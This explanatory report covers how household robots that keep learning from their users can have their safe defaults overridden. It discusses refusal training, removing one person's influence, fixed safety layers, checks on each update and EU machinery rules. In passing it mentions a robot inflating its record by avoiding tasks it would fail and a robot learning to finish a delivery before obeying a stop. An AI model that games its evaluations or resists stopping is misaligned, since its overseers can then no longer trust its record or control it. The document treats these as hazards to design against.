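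Of these protections, only refusal examples can create a missing default. Chen and colleagues automatically generated examples in which the robot begins to follow an unsafe instruction, approaches the objects and then returns to its resting position before any harm can happen. They mixed these with the same number of safe demonstrations, which doubled the training data. In simulation, π0's rate of dangerous completions fell from 33% to 4%, and it still completed 36% of the safe tasks.

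Most of the remaining failures were in pairs of tasks that looked and sounded alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one. The refusals used in training came from the same kinds of scenarios as the tests, so it isn't clear whether the robot would refuse a hazard that its training left out. The SAFI tests also showed that a robot can learn to refuse a task at the start but still finish it once it is under way.

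Refusal training can make a robot worse at ordinary work. Yin and colleagues trained a model called WoG on 6,000 normal demonstrations and 6,000 hazardous scenes where it should stay still. After training, it moved in 9.67% of hazardous scenes, down from 98.92%, though it still moved in 18% of scenes with a risk of falling objects. Its success rate fell from 73.7% to 64.1% on one set of harmless tasks and from 46.9% to 43.8% on another.

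Neither group went on to teach its refusing robot new chores. Until someone does, it would be safest to assume that a robot can forget a refusal as easily as it forgets how to hang up a cup. A manufacturer could keep the refusal examples in the replay buffer and repeat them each time the robot learns from its household. Engineers would also need to retest the refusals before releasing each update.

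## Removing what one person taught a shared robot

A replay buffer preserves whatever its examples show, including the habits of someone who has left the house. Suppose the father in the landing example moves out and asks the manufacturer to remove everything he taught the robot, while the mother and daughter want to keep what they taught it. Restoring a version from before his first shove would also erase what they have taught it since.

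Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, tested in simulation whether an operator can remove one person's influence on a shared robot and leave the rest. They found that whether this is possible depends on how people correct the robot.

### Two tasks and several teachers

In the delivery task, the robot picks up an object, carries it through a low or a high gap in a wall and puts it down in a goal area on the other side. In the arm task, a three-jointed arm lifts an object from a table, carries it over a block and places it on a shelf. Programs with fixed preferences simulate the users. In the delivery task, user A prefers the low gap and a low drop position, B prefers the high gap and a high position, and C prefers the high gap, a middle position and a slow robot. A harmful user, H, prefers the object just outside the goal area, so a robot that follows H fails the task.

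The robot starts with a policy trained on 200 demonstrations, which succeeds in about nine out of ten attempts at either task. Users A, B and C then have four sessions each, either alternating or in blocks. In each session, one user watches ten attempts and steps in when the robot does something they dislike. The software then fine-tunes the policy for 200 steps, drawing half of each training batch from that session's corrections, a quarter from the replay buffer of earlier corrections and a quarter from the original demonstrations.

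### The robot that never met the person

Pathak and Krishna define successful removal by comparison with the robot that would exist if the person had never taken part. They create that robot by rerunning all the other users' sessions from the start, with the same random numbers.

The target robot, taught only by the rest of the family, differs from one trained on their existing data. If the father had never sped the robot up, the mother might never have had to slow it down, so some of her corrections would not exist. A real manufacturer can't create the target robot because the rest of the family would have to repeat weeks of corrections with a different machine.

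Retraining the target robot with different random numbers slightly changes its actions. The researchers therefore measured the typical distance between the actions of these retrained robots and called it the noise floor. A removal method can't be expected to get closer to the target than that.

### After takeovers, order matters

The obvious way to remove what one person taught a shared robot is to delete their corrections and retrain the original policy once on the remaining data, in random order. Ordered replay instead repeats the remaining sessions one by one in their original order, with the same random seeds and the same mix of data in each batch.

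When users had corrected the robot by taking over, ordered replay reached the target, ending 0.91 noise floors away in the delivery task and 0.90 in the arm task. One-pass retraining ended 1.30 noise floors away in the delivery task.

One-pass retraining might have done badly because the other users' corrections still reflected the removed person. To test this, Pathak and Krishna had every user correct the original robot instead of the current one, so that nobody's corrections depended on anyone else's. One-pass retraining did just as badly in the delivery task, and its error in the arm task fell by only 26%.

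The main problem is that one-pass retraining loses the order of the lessons. Suppose each session moves the robot's landing speed halfway towards the speed that person prefers. The robot starts at 0.2 metres per second. The mother prefers 0.2 and the daughter prefers 0.6. After the father's sessions are removed, the mother and daughter each have two sessions left in the log.

| Training | Speed after each step | Final speed |
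|---|---|---|
| Original order: mother, daughter, mother, daughter | 0.20, 0.40, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Different order: daughter, mother, daughter, mother | 0.40, 0.30, 0.45, 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Everything mixed, with an average target of 0.4 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.38, 0.39 | 0.39 |

The daughter taught the robot last, so the target robot favours her. Mixing the sessions removes that advantage and moves the result towards the mother, who came first in each round. Pathak and Krishna found the same bias towards the first user, with one-pass retraining favouring user A when the order was A, B, C, and user C when they reversed it. Replaying the sessions in shuffled order also moved the robot away from the target, by 0.44 times the noise floor.

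Giving each session its total weight from the original training did not help. Early sessions have more total weight because every later session reuses them through the replay buffer. In one example, the first session accounted for 19% of all the training and the last for 9%, but the last session still had a strong effect because no training came after it.

### Nudges that carry someone else's habit

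In a takeover, the recorded correction is the person's own action. In a nudge, it is a blend:

$$\text{action} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{robot's action} + \alpha \times \text{person's action}$$

The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction. At $\alpha = 0.3$, 70% of the recorded action comes from the robot's own action, which reflects everyone who taught it earlier.

Suppose the father has taught the robot to cross the landing at 0.8 metres per second, and the grandmother corrects it because she wants it to cross at 0.1.

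| | With the father's lessons | If the father had never been there |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's own speed | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Recorded speed after a takeover | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recorded speed after a nudge, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0.59 | 0.17 |

If the manufacturer deletes the father's corrections but keeps the grandmother's nudges, the robot will train on a speed of 0.59, almost three times its default. The grandmother was trying to undo the father's override, but her data still reflects it.

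Pathak and Krishna tested seven correction strengths in the delivery task. At strengths from 0.2 to 0.6, ordered replay left the robot farther from the target robot than training noise could explain. At strengths from 0.2 to 0.45, the robot also followed the removed user's preferences 2 to 6 percentage points more often than the target robot did. The arm task gave a similar result at 0.3, the only strength they tried there. At strengths up to 0.6, one-pass retraining removed no more of the removed user's influence than leaving the robot alone did.

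Ordered replay worked at strengths of 0.8 and above, where the recorded action is mostly the person's own. It also worked at 0.1, probably because such weak nudges had taught the robot little that needed removing.

An engineer could try to rebuild the grandmother's corrections from the log, where she cut the robot's speed by 0.21, from 0.8 to 0.59. Applying the same cut to a robot that now travels at 0.2 gives −0.01 instead of the correct 0.17, so the robot would learn to creep backwards. This happens because people push harder against a robot that is further from what they want. In the experiments, this repair was worse than plain ordered replay at every strength.

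Pathak and Krishna also tried a repair that used each user's true preferred action, which no manufacturer could do. At strengths up to 0.3, it removed 43% to 64% of the excess preference for the removed user's habits, but it hardly changed how far the robot's actions were from the target. The removed person had also influenced the situations in which the others corrected the robot, and the log contains no corrections for situations that never came up.

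Whether ordered replay fails after nudges depends partly on what deletion should achieve. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, distinguish two standards. Deletion as confidentiality requires everything to look as if the person had never taken part. Under deletion as control, the system only has to end in a state it could plausibly have reached from the other people's unchanged inputs. By this second standard, if Bob copies Alice's posts on a public bulletin board, his copies can stay after she deletes hers.

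Ordered replay meets the second standard if the grandmother's recorded nudges count as her own input, which is debatable since the robot contributed 70% of each one. Either way, a family that wants its stair default back needs the stricter standard, because a robot that crosses the landing at 0.59 is dangerous no matter whose data it learned from.

### Carrying on without the person

The manufacturer could also keep the current robot, stop taking corrections from the person and let everyone else keep teaching it. Pathak and Krishna tried this with the harmful user H. After training with A, B and H, the arm succeeded in 33% of attempts, compared with 60% for an arm trained without H.

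H's habit of putting the object outside the goal disappeared quickly, because the remaining users corrected it every time. On the arm, this took two rounds of sessions. In the delivery task, the robot kept using H's preferred gap for longer. The table shows how much more often it used that gap than the target robot did, when users had corrected it by takeover and all the remaining users preferred the other gap. The rows are parallel runs from the same starting point.

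| | When H left | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H's corrections stay in the replay buffer | +0.66 | +0.18 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| H's corrections deleted from the buffer | +0.66 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

With the buffer intact, the robot kept practising H's habit. If H supplied a third of the stored corrections, H's corrections would make up about 8% of every new training batch. That share shrinks as other people add corrections, but it doesn't reach zero. The two runs differed only in whether H's data was deleted from the buffer. Deleting it requires no retraining and is worth doing whenever someone leaves, even if the manufacturer plans a more thorough removal later.

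When the remaining users disagreed about the gap, H's habit faded completely with or without the deletion. Fading also depends on people noticing the habit. When users noticed only 40% of the things they disliked, slightly more of the habit seemed to remain after four rounds, although with ten runs this could have been chance. A family that has grown used to a fast robot on the landing may not correct it at all, in which case the default would not return.

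### Editing the network directly

Retraining takes time, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a person's influence from the finished network. Pathak and Krishna tried two, and both damaged the robot.

**Training against the person's data** adjusts the policy's weights so that it fits the removed user's corrections worse while still fitting everyone else's. On the arm, this lowered task success from 76% to 54% and left the robot ten noise floors from the target. The procedure doesn't specify how much worse the fit should become, so training can continue after the person's influence is gone and start to damage skills that the other users need.

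**Deleting an add-on** is an easy way to remove one person's teaching only if nothing else has trained alongside it. The researchers froze the original policy and gave each user a small add-on network, trained only in that user's sessions. When they deleted one add-on, the arm's success rate fell to 2%, because each add-on had trained while the others were active and had learned to work with them. For example, the father's add-on might raise the landing speed from 0.2 to 0.8, and the mother's later one might lower it by 0.6. If his is then deleted, the speed becomes −0.4 and the robot tries to reverse.

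The order of training also affects methods that work against the unwanted data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that use only the data to be forgotten. In a model with a single weight, each step moves the weight further from the value that fits that data, by a fixed share of the current distance. Two models that learned the same lessons in different orders start with slightly different weights. If the share is 10%, the gap between them grows by 10% per step and is almost seven times as large after 20 steps. The two models therefore can't both end up matching the same retrained model.

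Yu and colleagues proved this for linear models and found similar divergence in language models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. Forgetting was usually slowest when the unwanted data had come last in training. If robots behave the same way, the most recent teacher's lessons would be the hardest to remove. The proof doesn't cover Pathak and Krishna's version, which also trained on the other users' corrections.

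More selective editing does less damage to large robot models. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) starts with examples of the behaviour to remove, examples of behaviour to keep, and similar-looking cases that the edit must not affect. The method chooses the layers that matter most for the unwanted behaviour and least for the rest. It then trains small add-ons for those layers in three stages, one each for the parts of the model that process images, connect images to language, and produce actions.

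On OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion weights, VLA-Forget scored the same for forgetting as plain training against the data. But the robot still completed 78% of its tasks after VLA-Forget, compared with 40% after plain training. On a second model, π0-FAST, the figures were 75% and 38%. Editing only the image-processing part of OpenVLA left the robot completing 65% of its tasks and behaving unsafely in 12% of tests, compared with 5% after VLA-Forget.

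VLA-Forget is an approximate method that does not guarantee erasure, and Ranjan and Polyzou warn that repeated removal requests could gradually degrade a robot. It also works from fixed sets of examples, so it can suppress fast crossings if someone supplies examples of them. It cannot identify how the father changed the grandmother's corrections.

### Working out who taught a behaviour

A family may want to know who taught the robot to speed before removing anyone's teaching. Pathak and Krishna define a user's true influence on a behaviour as how much the behaviour changes when they rerun everything without that user. They then tested whether an operator could estimate that influence from the log.

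The researchers tested a case with three users, one of them (H) clearly harmful. They removed each user in turn by ordered replay and measured how much the behaviour changed. This correctly identified H as the most influential user in 85% to 95% of runs.

They also tried six users with random preferences and ranked them by their influence on the robot's drop position, choice of gap and speed. In the table, 1 means the estimated ranking matches the true one and 0 means the two are unrelated.

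| Method | Takeovers | Nudges, $\alpha = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each user by ordered replay | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Remove each session in turn | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Count corrections that push the behaviour each way | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Estimate from logged changes to the weights | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Random ranking | −0.01 | 0.05 |

Ordered replay took about 18,000 training steps and ranked the users no better than counting their corrections, which required no training. But it identified the most influential user 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 17% for counting or guessing. Some of the error may come from the true ranking, because each user's influence was measured with a single noisy rerun.

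A manufacturer could reasonably use such a log to find one person whose corrections make the robot fail, but it shouldn't use it to tell a family which member is most to blame for the robot becoming slightly too fast.

### From scripted users to a family

Pathak and Krishna's users never changed their minds, and each used one kind of correction at one fixed strength. A real father might shove the robot on Monday, take over on Tuesday and leave it alone on Wednesday. The policies were also small networks that received a few numbers rather than camera images. Nobody has shown that ordered replay works on a large robot model or with real people.

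The measured differences were also small. Even before any removal, the robot that had learned from everyone was only 1.0 to 1.75 noise floors from the target, so the conclusions depend on averages over many runs. An engineer with one robot and one family might not be able to tell a good removal from a mediocre one, especially without a target robot for comparison.

Real people also adapt to the robot. In *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026), simulated robots moved objects to where they predicted residents would need them. The researchers retrained the robots every five days on records that included the robots' own actions. On fixed recordings of human behaviour, two existing methods scored 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When a language model played a resident who reacted to the robot, the same methods scored 0.22 and 0.002. The robots' mistakes changed the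 home, and the next round of training used records of those changes.

Patel and Chernova then removed from the training data the actions that residents had rejected. This made the robot less useful. The share of work it saved the resident fell by 14.3 percentage points, and the share of the resident's actions it disrupted rose by 19.1. They suggest that the cleaned data looked even less like the homes the robot worked in. They deleted the robot's mistakes rather than a person's corrections, but the result is a good reason to retest a robot after any deletion, even of plainly bad data.

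### Better behaviour with the traces intact

A robot can stop showing a person's habits and still contain evidence that it trained on their data. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed this on a real arm that had learned from 130 demonstrations to move a cup. Thirty of them taught it to let go in the wrong place, which knocked things over. The researchers edited the trained policy to correct its movements when releasing the cup, then tested whether it still fitted the 30 recordings more closely than similar ones it had never seen. A score of 1 means the test can always distinguish the two sets, and 0.5 is chance.

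| | Original | Edited | Retrained without the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small policy: successes in 20 trials | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Small policy: trace score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| π0.5: successes in 20 trials | 2 | 17 | 19 |
| π0.5: trace score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The edit repaired most of the behaviour but left the trace score unchanged. In the small policy, the edit changed the part of the movement where good and bad demonstrations diverge, which was about 9% of the recorded frames. The test averaged over whole recordings, and the policy still retained the rest of them.

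This may not matter if the family removes someone because their corrections were harmful, but it does if the father has withdrawn his consent. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that an outsider may be able to tell what a model was trained on without access to its internals. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on half of a set of simulated recordings, then showed it the images and instructions from both halves. The model's movements were smoother for recordings it had trained on, and smoothness alone separated the two halves almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.999. Someone with a video of the father's session could use the same method to find out whether the robot had learned from it.

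Pathak and Krishna found much weaker traces in their small networks. The highest score for a removed user was 0.59, on the arm with nudges. Ordered replay and one-pass retraining each brought it back to about 0.5.

### What to log, and when to delete it

Ordered replay is possible only if the manufacturer has kept the right records from the beginning, which must include more than a list of who gave which corrections.

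| Record | Why an engineer needs it |
|---|---|
| Who corrected the robot, and the order of sessions | To leave one person out and repeat the rest in sequence |
| Each correction and the robot's own action at that moment | To tell takeovers from nudges and see how much of the robot's action each one contains |
| Random seed, number of training steps and batch mix | To repeat each update exactly |
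| Original policy and demonstrations | To provide a starting point and the fixed part of each batch |
| Saved copies of the policy | To save computing time, though replay can also start from the original policy |

In Pathak and Krishna's experiments, replaying the complete log reproduced the current policy exactly. A manufacturer could run the same check before anyone asks for removal. If the replayed policy differs from the robot's current one, something is missing from the log.

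The log is a privacy risk because it records how each person behaved at home over weeks or months. Every copy of the policy saved after someone's first session also contains their influence. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend deleting the log and those copies once the replay is done. The replay can produce a new log of the remaining sessions for the next removal request, but if people used nudges, that log will still carry some of the removed person's influence.

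Saved policies resemble back-ups, which already cause trouble under European privacy law. The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reviews how 764 organisations handle deletion requests. Half of the national authorities that responded had concerns about back-ups, and many organisations had no specific procedure for them. The board accepts that editing a back-up isn't always advisable, but says organisations should then keep track of deletion requests and apply them to any system they restore. Otherwise, an engineer who rolls the robot back to fix an unrelated fault could also restore the father's habits.

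People who withdraw consent can ask for their data to be deleted if the organisation has no other legal basis for using it, but a legal duty to keep records can override that request. The EU's machinery rules, published on EUR-Lex, say that some machines that change their own behaviour must keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. These machines must also keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each software upload. Both kinds of record are kept only to show the authorities that the machine complies.

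These rules may not apply to every home robot. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, the 2021 proposal excluded household appliances already covered by certain other EU directives. A manufacturer that must keep safety records could store them separately from the training log. It could then delete the father's corrections and keep the evidence that the robot slowed down near the stairs.

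## Keeping learned changes inside fixed limits

Restoring old weights, rewriting notes and replaying logs all repair a default after learning has overridden it. Designers can also make a default that learning can't override, as makers of robot vacuums have done for years. A robot vacuum backs away when its sensors detect the top of a staircase, whatever its cleaning plan.

### What a fixed reflex costs

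iRobot's *Reflexes* describes this behaviour in the Create 3, a programmable robot for education from the company that makes the Roomba. When the robot detects a drop, it moves away, and this movement takes priority over any command from the user until the robot is clear.

The reflex works only if other limits hold too. According to iRobot's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides*, the software caps the robot's speed at 0.306 metres per second, because a faster robot might not stop in time after it detects a drop. With the safety features off, the robot can reach 0.460 metres per second. If it braked at 0.9 metres per second squared, the documented limit on its commanded acceleration, it would need about 5 centimetres to stop from the lower speed and 12 centimetres from the higher one. The cliff sensors are only at the front, so the software also restricts reversing. The robot can back up briefly after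 driving forward, but if someone picks it up and moves it, it has to drive forward before it can reverse.

A learned policy that could raise the robot's top speed or reverse freely would make the cliff reflex ineffective without changing the reflex itself. Designers who want to preserve a default also have to prevent learning from changing anything that default depends on.

If learning can't weaken a default, it also can't correct that default when it is wrong. techyes' *Need to trap a Roomba?* describes a video of a Roomba trapped inside a rectangle on a patterned rug because it treated the dark lines as drops. Ben Kehoe, a research scientist at iRobot, explained that the sensor shines a light at the floor and detects the reflection. A very dark carpet reflects too little light for the sensor to distinguish it from a staircase. Even if the owner carried the robot over the line every morning,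 it still wouldn't cross on its own the next day.

After a hundred harmless crossings, a learning robot might work out that the line is only a pattern. But the same learning rule could teach it that a staircase is harmless because the stair gate has been shut a hundred times. iRobot chose to improve the sensor instead. Kehoe said newer models no longer had the problem, but that finding a reliable solution at a reasonable cost had taken years.

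Other manufacturers have accepted that some carpets will stay dirty so that their robots don't fall. Roborock's *Why does robot cleanner refuse to clean the dark carpet?* tells owners that they can't disable the cliff sensors, because most homes need them. Ecovacs' *Will my DEEBOT work on dark or black surface?* (2020) says that no adjustment will correct the robot's behaviour on dark surfaces.

People can switch off some safety features that learning can't change. KIPR's *Professional Development Workshop* (2024) has participants disable the Create 3's reflexes and safety limits as part of its setup. This is a setting rather than an override, because a person chooses it. iRobot limits the consequences by turning the safety features back on whenever the robot runs one of its built-in autonomous behaviours.

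### Switching to a trusted controller

A cliff reflex responds to only one danger, and only once the robot has reached it. Engineers have developed more general safety layers that act earlier.

The Simplex architecture combines two controllers with a switch. The learned controller does the chores. The trusted controller is simple enough to test thoroughly and may do little more than stop the robot. The switch monitors the robot and changes over to the trusted controller early enough for it to succeed.

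Suppose the trusted controller brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and the switch takes a tenth of a second to act. At speed $v$, the robot needs

$$0.1v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 0.5} = 0.1v + v^2$$

metres to stop. At 0.8 metres per second, the trusted controller has to take over 0.72 metres from the stairs. At 0.4 it can wait until 0.20 metres. Real designers would add a margin, and would return control to the learned controller only once the robot was well clear, so that the two didn't alternate rapidly at the limit.

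This design assumes that the trusted controller can always bring the robot to a safe state, but braking won't do that if the robot is pouring hot oil.

### Blocking forbidden actions

A shield checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that could lead to a forbidden result. It has to look ahead, because an action can be harmless in itself and still leave the robot with no safe next move.

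Suppose the robot crosses the landing in steps. In each step it can drive fast and cover two squares, drive slowly and cover one, or stand still, but it can't stand still right after a fast step. If it took a fast step three squares from the drop, it would end up one square away and unable to stop, so even a slow step would take it over the edge. The shield must therefore block the fast step at three squares. At four squares it can allow a fast step, because the robot would still have room for a slow step before stopping.

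Designers can work out such a list completely for a small grid. In a real house they have to group many situations together, so the shield will either block some harmless actions or miss some dangerous ones. The robot should also record which actions the shield replaced, for the same reason it should record forced stops.

### Slowing down as the stairs get closer

A control barrier function is a number that stays positive as long as the robot is safe. For the staircase, it can simply be the distance $d$ to the top step. The safety layer doesn't let this number shrink too quickly:

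$$v \leq \alpha d,$$

where $v$ is the speed at which the robot approaches the stairs and $\alpha$ is a constant that the designers choose. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the robot may approach at 0.6 metres per second from 0.6 metres away and at 0.1 from 0.1 metres away. The table shows what happens if the learned policy always requests 0.8.

| Distance to the stairs | Fastest approach allowed | Actual speed |
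|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

The robot slows smoothly once it is 0.8 metres from the stairs. It is 0.29 metres away after one second, 0.11 after two and 0.04 after three, and in theory it never reaches the edge. The layer changes the policy's action only as much as necessary, whereas Simplex replaces the learned controller.

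To stay within the limit, the robot must be able to decelerate at $\alpha v$, which is at most 0.8 metres per second squared here. If the designers had set $\alpha$ to 2, the robot could have kept its full speed until the distance fell to 0.4 metres, but it would then have had to brake at 1.6 metres per second squared. A robot with the Create 3's acceleration limit of 0.9 could follow the original rule but could not brake hard enough with $\alpha$ set to 2.

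The rule also depends on an accurate distance reading. If the sensor reads 0.1 metres too far, the robot will reach the real edge while still moving at 0.1 metres per second. Designers can subtract the largest expected error from every reading, but the robot will then usually stop short of the edge.

This barrier prevents a fall, but it doesn't preserve the stair default. The designers wanted the robot to move at 0.2 metres per second anywhere within 1.5 metres of the staircase, but at that distance the barrier allows 1.5 metres per second. It also restricts only movement towards the stairs, so a robot could pass along the top step at 0.8 metres per second, 30 centimetres from the edge, without breaking the rule. To keep the default, the designers would have to add a cap of 0.2 metres per second in every direction within that zone. The cap holds whichever learned number has changed, because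 it applies to the robot's action. Projection can't guarantee this when it bounds a single parameter.

### What the layers have to know

| Design | What it has to sense | What the designers have to know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff reflex | A drop beside the robot | How a drop looks to the sensor, and the speed from which the robot can still stop |
| Simplex architecture | The robot's position and speed, early enough to switch | A safe state, and a controller that can reliably reach it |
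| Shield | Which of its listed situations the robot is in | The forbidden results, and the actions that can lead to them |
| Control barrier function | The distance to the hazard, updated continually | A formula for safety, and how the robot responds to commands |

None of these designs can protect against a hazard that the designers left out. For example, a speed cap near the stairs won't stop the robot from throwing away letters, and even a perfect emergency brake won't make it return to a hall it has learned to avoid.

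Limits can also conflict. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha et al., 2026), a survey of robots that continue to learn after release, describes a humanoid reaching into a cabinet with so many surfaces to avoid that it may be unable to satisfy every constraint. One method relaxes the constraints while keeping the violations as small as possible. If a household robot had stairs in front of it and a toddler running up behind, its designers would need to have already decided which limit matters more.

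The survey also covers barriers that the robot learns from examples of safe and unsafe states. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such limits should change over time, because the robot's body and surroundings do. That would help when someone moves a bookcase, but later experience can override a learned limit. A safer compromise would let learning tighten the limit but never loosen it beyond the factory value.

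Another method, CBF-RL, applies the barrier during training. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a separate safety filter at runtime. This is attractive for a robot whose policy is finished. If the robot keeps learning, the filter is worth keeping, because the safe behaviour would be stored in the policy weights and later training could weaken it.

### Five checks before an update

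A safety layer acts on one movement at a time. Nguyen and colleagues propose also checking each learned change before the robot adopts it, and they sort the available methods into five layers. Such a check would apply, for example, if the father's shoves had produced an update that would make the robot slightly faster near the stairs.

The first layer limits the size of each change, so that engineers can detect and reverse a bad one. If no update may raise the speed by more than 0.05 metres per second, a morning of hard shoving can't take the robot from 0.2 to 0.8. Twelve updates could still add up to that increase, so engineers also need to limit the total change from the factory version. The survey suggests allowing smaller changes when the robot is less certain about their effects. After a repair that replaces its gripper, for example, the robot would make only small changes to its grasp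 until it had tested them.

Next, the robot tries the update in a simulator or a learned model of the world. The test is only as accurate as the model. If the simulated brakes slow the robot at 0.9 metres per second squared but the worn real ones slow it at only 0.6, a robot travelling at 0.5 metres per second will stop in 14 centimetres in the simulator and 21 on the landing. Nguyen and colleagues count such changes in the body as a separate source of risk, because a wrong model of the body undermines every check that relies on it.

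The third layer, called monotonicity, rejects any update that makes the robot worse at a protected safety skill, even if it improves everything else. An overall score can hide such a loss. Suppose 2% of the robot's tests involve stairs. An update raises its success on the other tests from 90% to 95% but cuts its success near stairs from 100% to 50%. The average rises from 90.2% to 94.1%, even though the robot no longer reliably follows its default near stairs.

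The fourth layer compares the robot's changing goals with what its operator and users want. This matters most when the robot writes its own goals. In some systems, a language model writes the reward as code, which an engineer can read. Learning from shoves and praise produces no such code, so the robot would have to describe the change to the family in terms they could judge, such as "I plan to cross the landing faster, including beside the stairs."

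Finally, people can pause learning, return the robot to a known good state and protect chosen components from any change. Unlike the other four, this layer still works after the robot has adopted an update. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that software could help enforce this layer by turning safety standards into rules and checking each proposed update against them. They take the idea from ShieldAgent, which checks the behaviour of software agents against written policies. ShieldAgent had a recall of 90.1%, so it missed about one violation in ten, too many for it to be the only safeguard on a heavy robot.

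### The check that nobody enforces

Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces the third layer. This is not surprising, since they introduced the idea themselves, as a safety version of the familiar problem of forgetting. The layer is also difficult to implement, because a robot has to forget some things. After a repair, it should discard its old estimate of how its gripper moves but keep its habit of slowing down near people.

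Testing for a rare failure also takes many runs. If a robot passes 100 independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3%. At that rate, a robot that crosses the landing ten times a day could still speed about twice a week. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, which is practical in simulation but not on a real staircase.

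Small losses can also accumulate. If engineers compare each update only with the previous one, every step may look like random variation while the robot gets steadily worse. Comparing every update with the factory version as well would reveal the trend.

To measure such losses over a robot's lifetime, the survey proposes a safety-regression rate:

$$\sigma(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau \leq T} \mathbf{1}\bigl[s_\tau \notin C(s_\tau)\bigr]$$

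Here $s_\tau$ is the state of the robot's whole system at update step $\tau$, including its policy and memory, and $C(s_\tau)$ is the region that its safety requirements allow. The bracket equals 1 if the state is outside that region and 0 otherwise. If two of 50 weekly updates leave the robot moving too fast near the stairs, and engineers correct the fault each time before the next update, the rate is $2/50 = 0.04$.

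The rate doesn't reflect how serious a violation was or how often anyone was exposed to it. A version that engineers withdrew within an hour counts the same as one that ran all week in a house with a toddler. Engineers would also want to record the number of unsafe stair crossings.

### Watching the robot after release

Engineers can compare a robot's behaviour across updates by running the same tests after each one. For the landing robot, these might include approaching the stairs with and without laundry, in daylight and at night. The test scenes should stay out of the training data, or the robot may learn those scenes instead of the default.

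Records of everyday use can't replace such tests. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a robot that partly chooses its own tasks can earn a misleadingly high score by avoiding tasks it is likely to fail. The robot that stopped tidying the hall, for example, would add no failures to its record there. Engineers therefore have to deliberately send a robot to the hall or the staircase to test it.

The safety layer can give early warning if it logs every time it changes the policy's action. Suppose the policy originally chose 0.2 metres per second near the stairs, and after weeks of shoves it chooses 0.6. The speed cap still holds the robot to 0.2, so the family notices nothing. But the log will record the layer intervening on every approach, when it previously never had to. The policy no longer slows the robot near the stairs, so only the cap does. If the sensor that detects the stairs then fails,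 the cap will fail too.

The layer can also intervene too often. If a robot stops at every dark rug, its owner is likely to look for a way to turn off its sensors. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring false alarms per day and how long a system takes to recover from a fault, as well as accuracy.

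They also recommend letting users review what a robot has adapted to, pause further adaptation or reset it. These controls have to be simple, because private homes have little technical support. For the landing robot, the family should be able to see that it has learned to drive faster, and to restore the old speed without calling an engineer.

Engineers need to take care over what they restore in a rollback. Nguyen and colleagues describe a robot's state as its policy, perception, memory, planning and body settings, and warn that a change to one can affect the others. An old policy combined with new memories could behave in ways nobody has tested, so these parts should be restored together. Body settings are an exception, because calibration from before a repair would be wrong for the repaired arm. Engineers should also pause learning when they roll the robot back, or the same shoves will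 produce the same override six weeks later.

The survey finds that developers increasingly make changes after release through small add-ons, prompts or external memory, which are easier to test and reverse than changes to the main model. Using these methods also leaves a clearer record for anyone investigating why a robot sped up.

### Evidence from real robots

There is little evidence yet on how well these checks work in homes. Nguyen and colleagues report that most humanoid systems stay frozen after release and that no benchmark tests whether a humanoid can keep improving safely as its home and body change.

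Some individual protections have worked on physical robots in trials. One G1 crossed a beam 20 centimetres wide twenty times without failing. A planner that engineers could interpret chose where it should step, and a learned component adjusted those choices. SafeFall, designed as a last resort, predicts unavoidable falls and moves the robot to protect its vulnerable parts. Its developers tested it on a full-size humanoid by pulling the robot over with ropes at 3 metres per second. Neither result shows whether these protections would still work after months of corrections from a family.

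Robot vacuums have been in homes for much longer, but the public evidence about their updates is mostly anecdotal. In *Robot Vac*, a post on the electronics company Wyze's user forum, an owner reports that a vacuum cleaned black workshop mats very well until its first software update. After that, it rolled onto the edge of each mat and backed away. One owner's account can't establish the cause, and a manufacturer's update is different from behaviour learned from a user. But a fixed set of tests that included a black mat could have revealed a change like this before release.

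### What the EU's machinery law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Besides the record-keeping duties that affect deletion, it includes several requirements that directly concern overrides.

| Requirement | What it would mean on the landing |
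|---|---|
| The risk assessment covers foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution | Before selling the robot, the manufacturer considers what months of shoves could teach it |
| Neither the machine nor its operators can change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning | No amount of shoving can raise the speed near the stairs to a dangerous level |
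| The machine doesn't act beyond its defined task and movement space | A robot approved for one floor doesn't teach itself to use the stairs |
| It is possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe | Someone can always restore the slow crossing |
| Nothing prevents the machine from stopping after a stop command | The robot can't learn to finish its delivery first |

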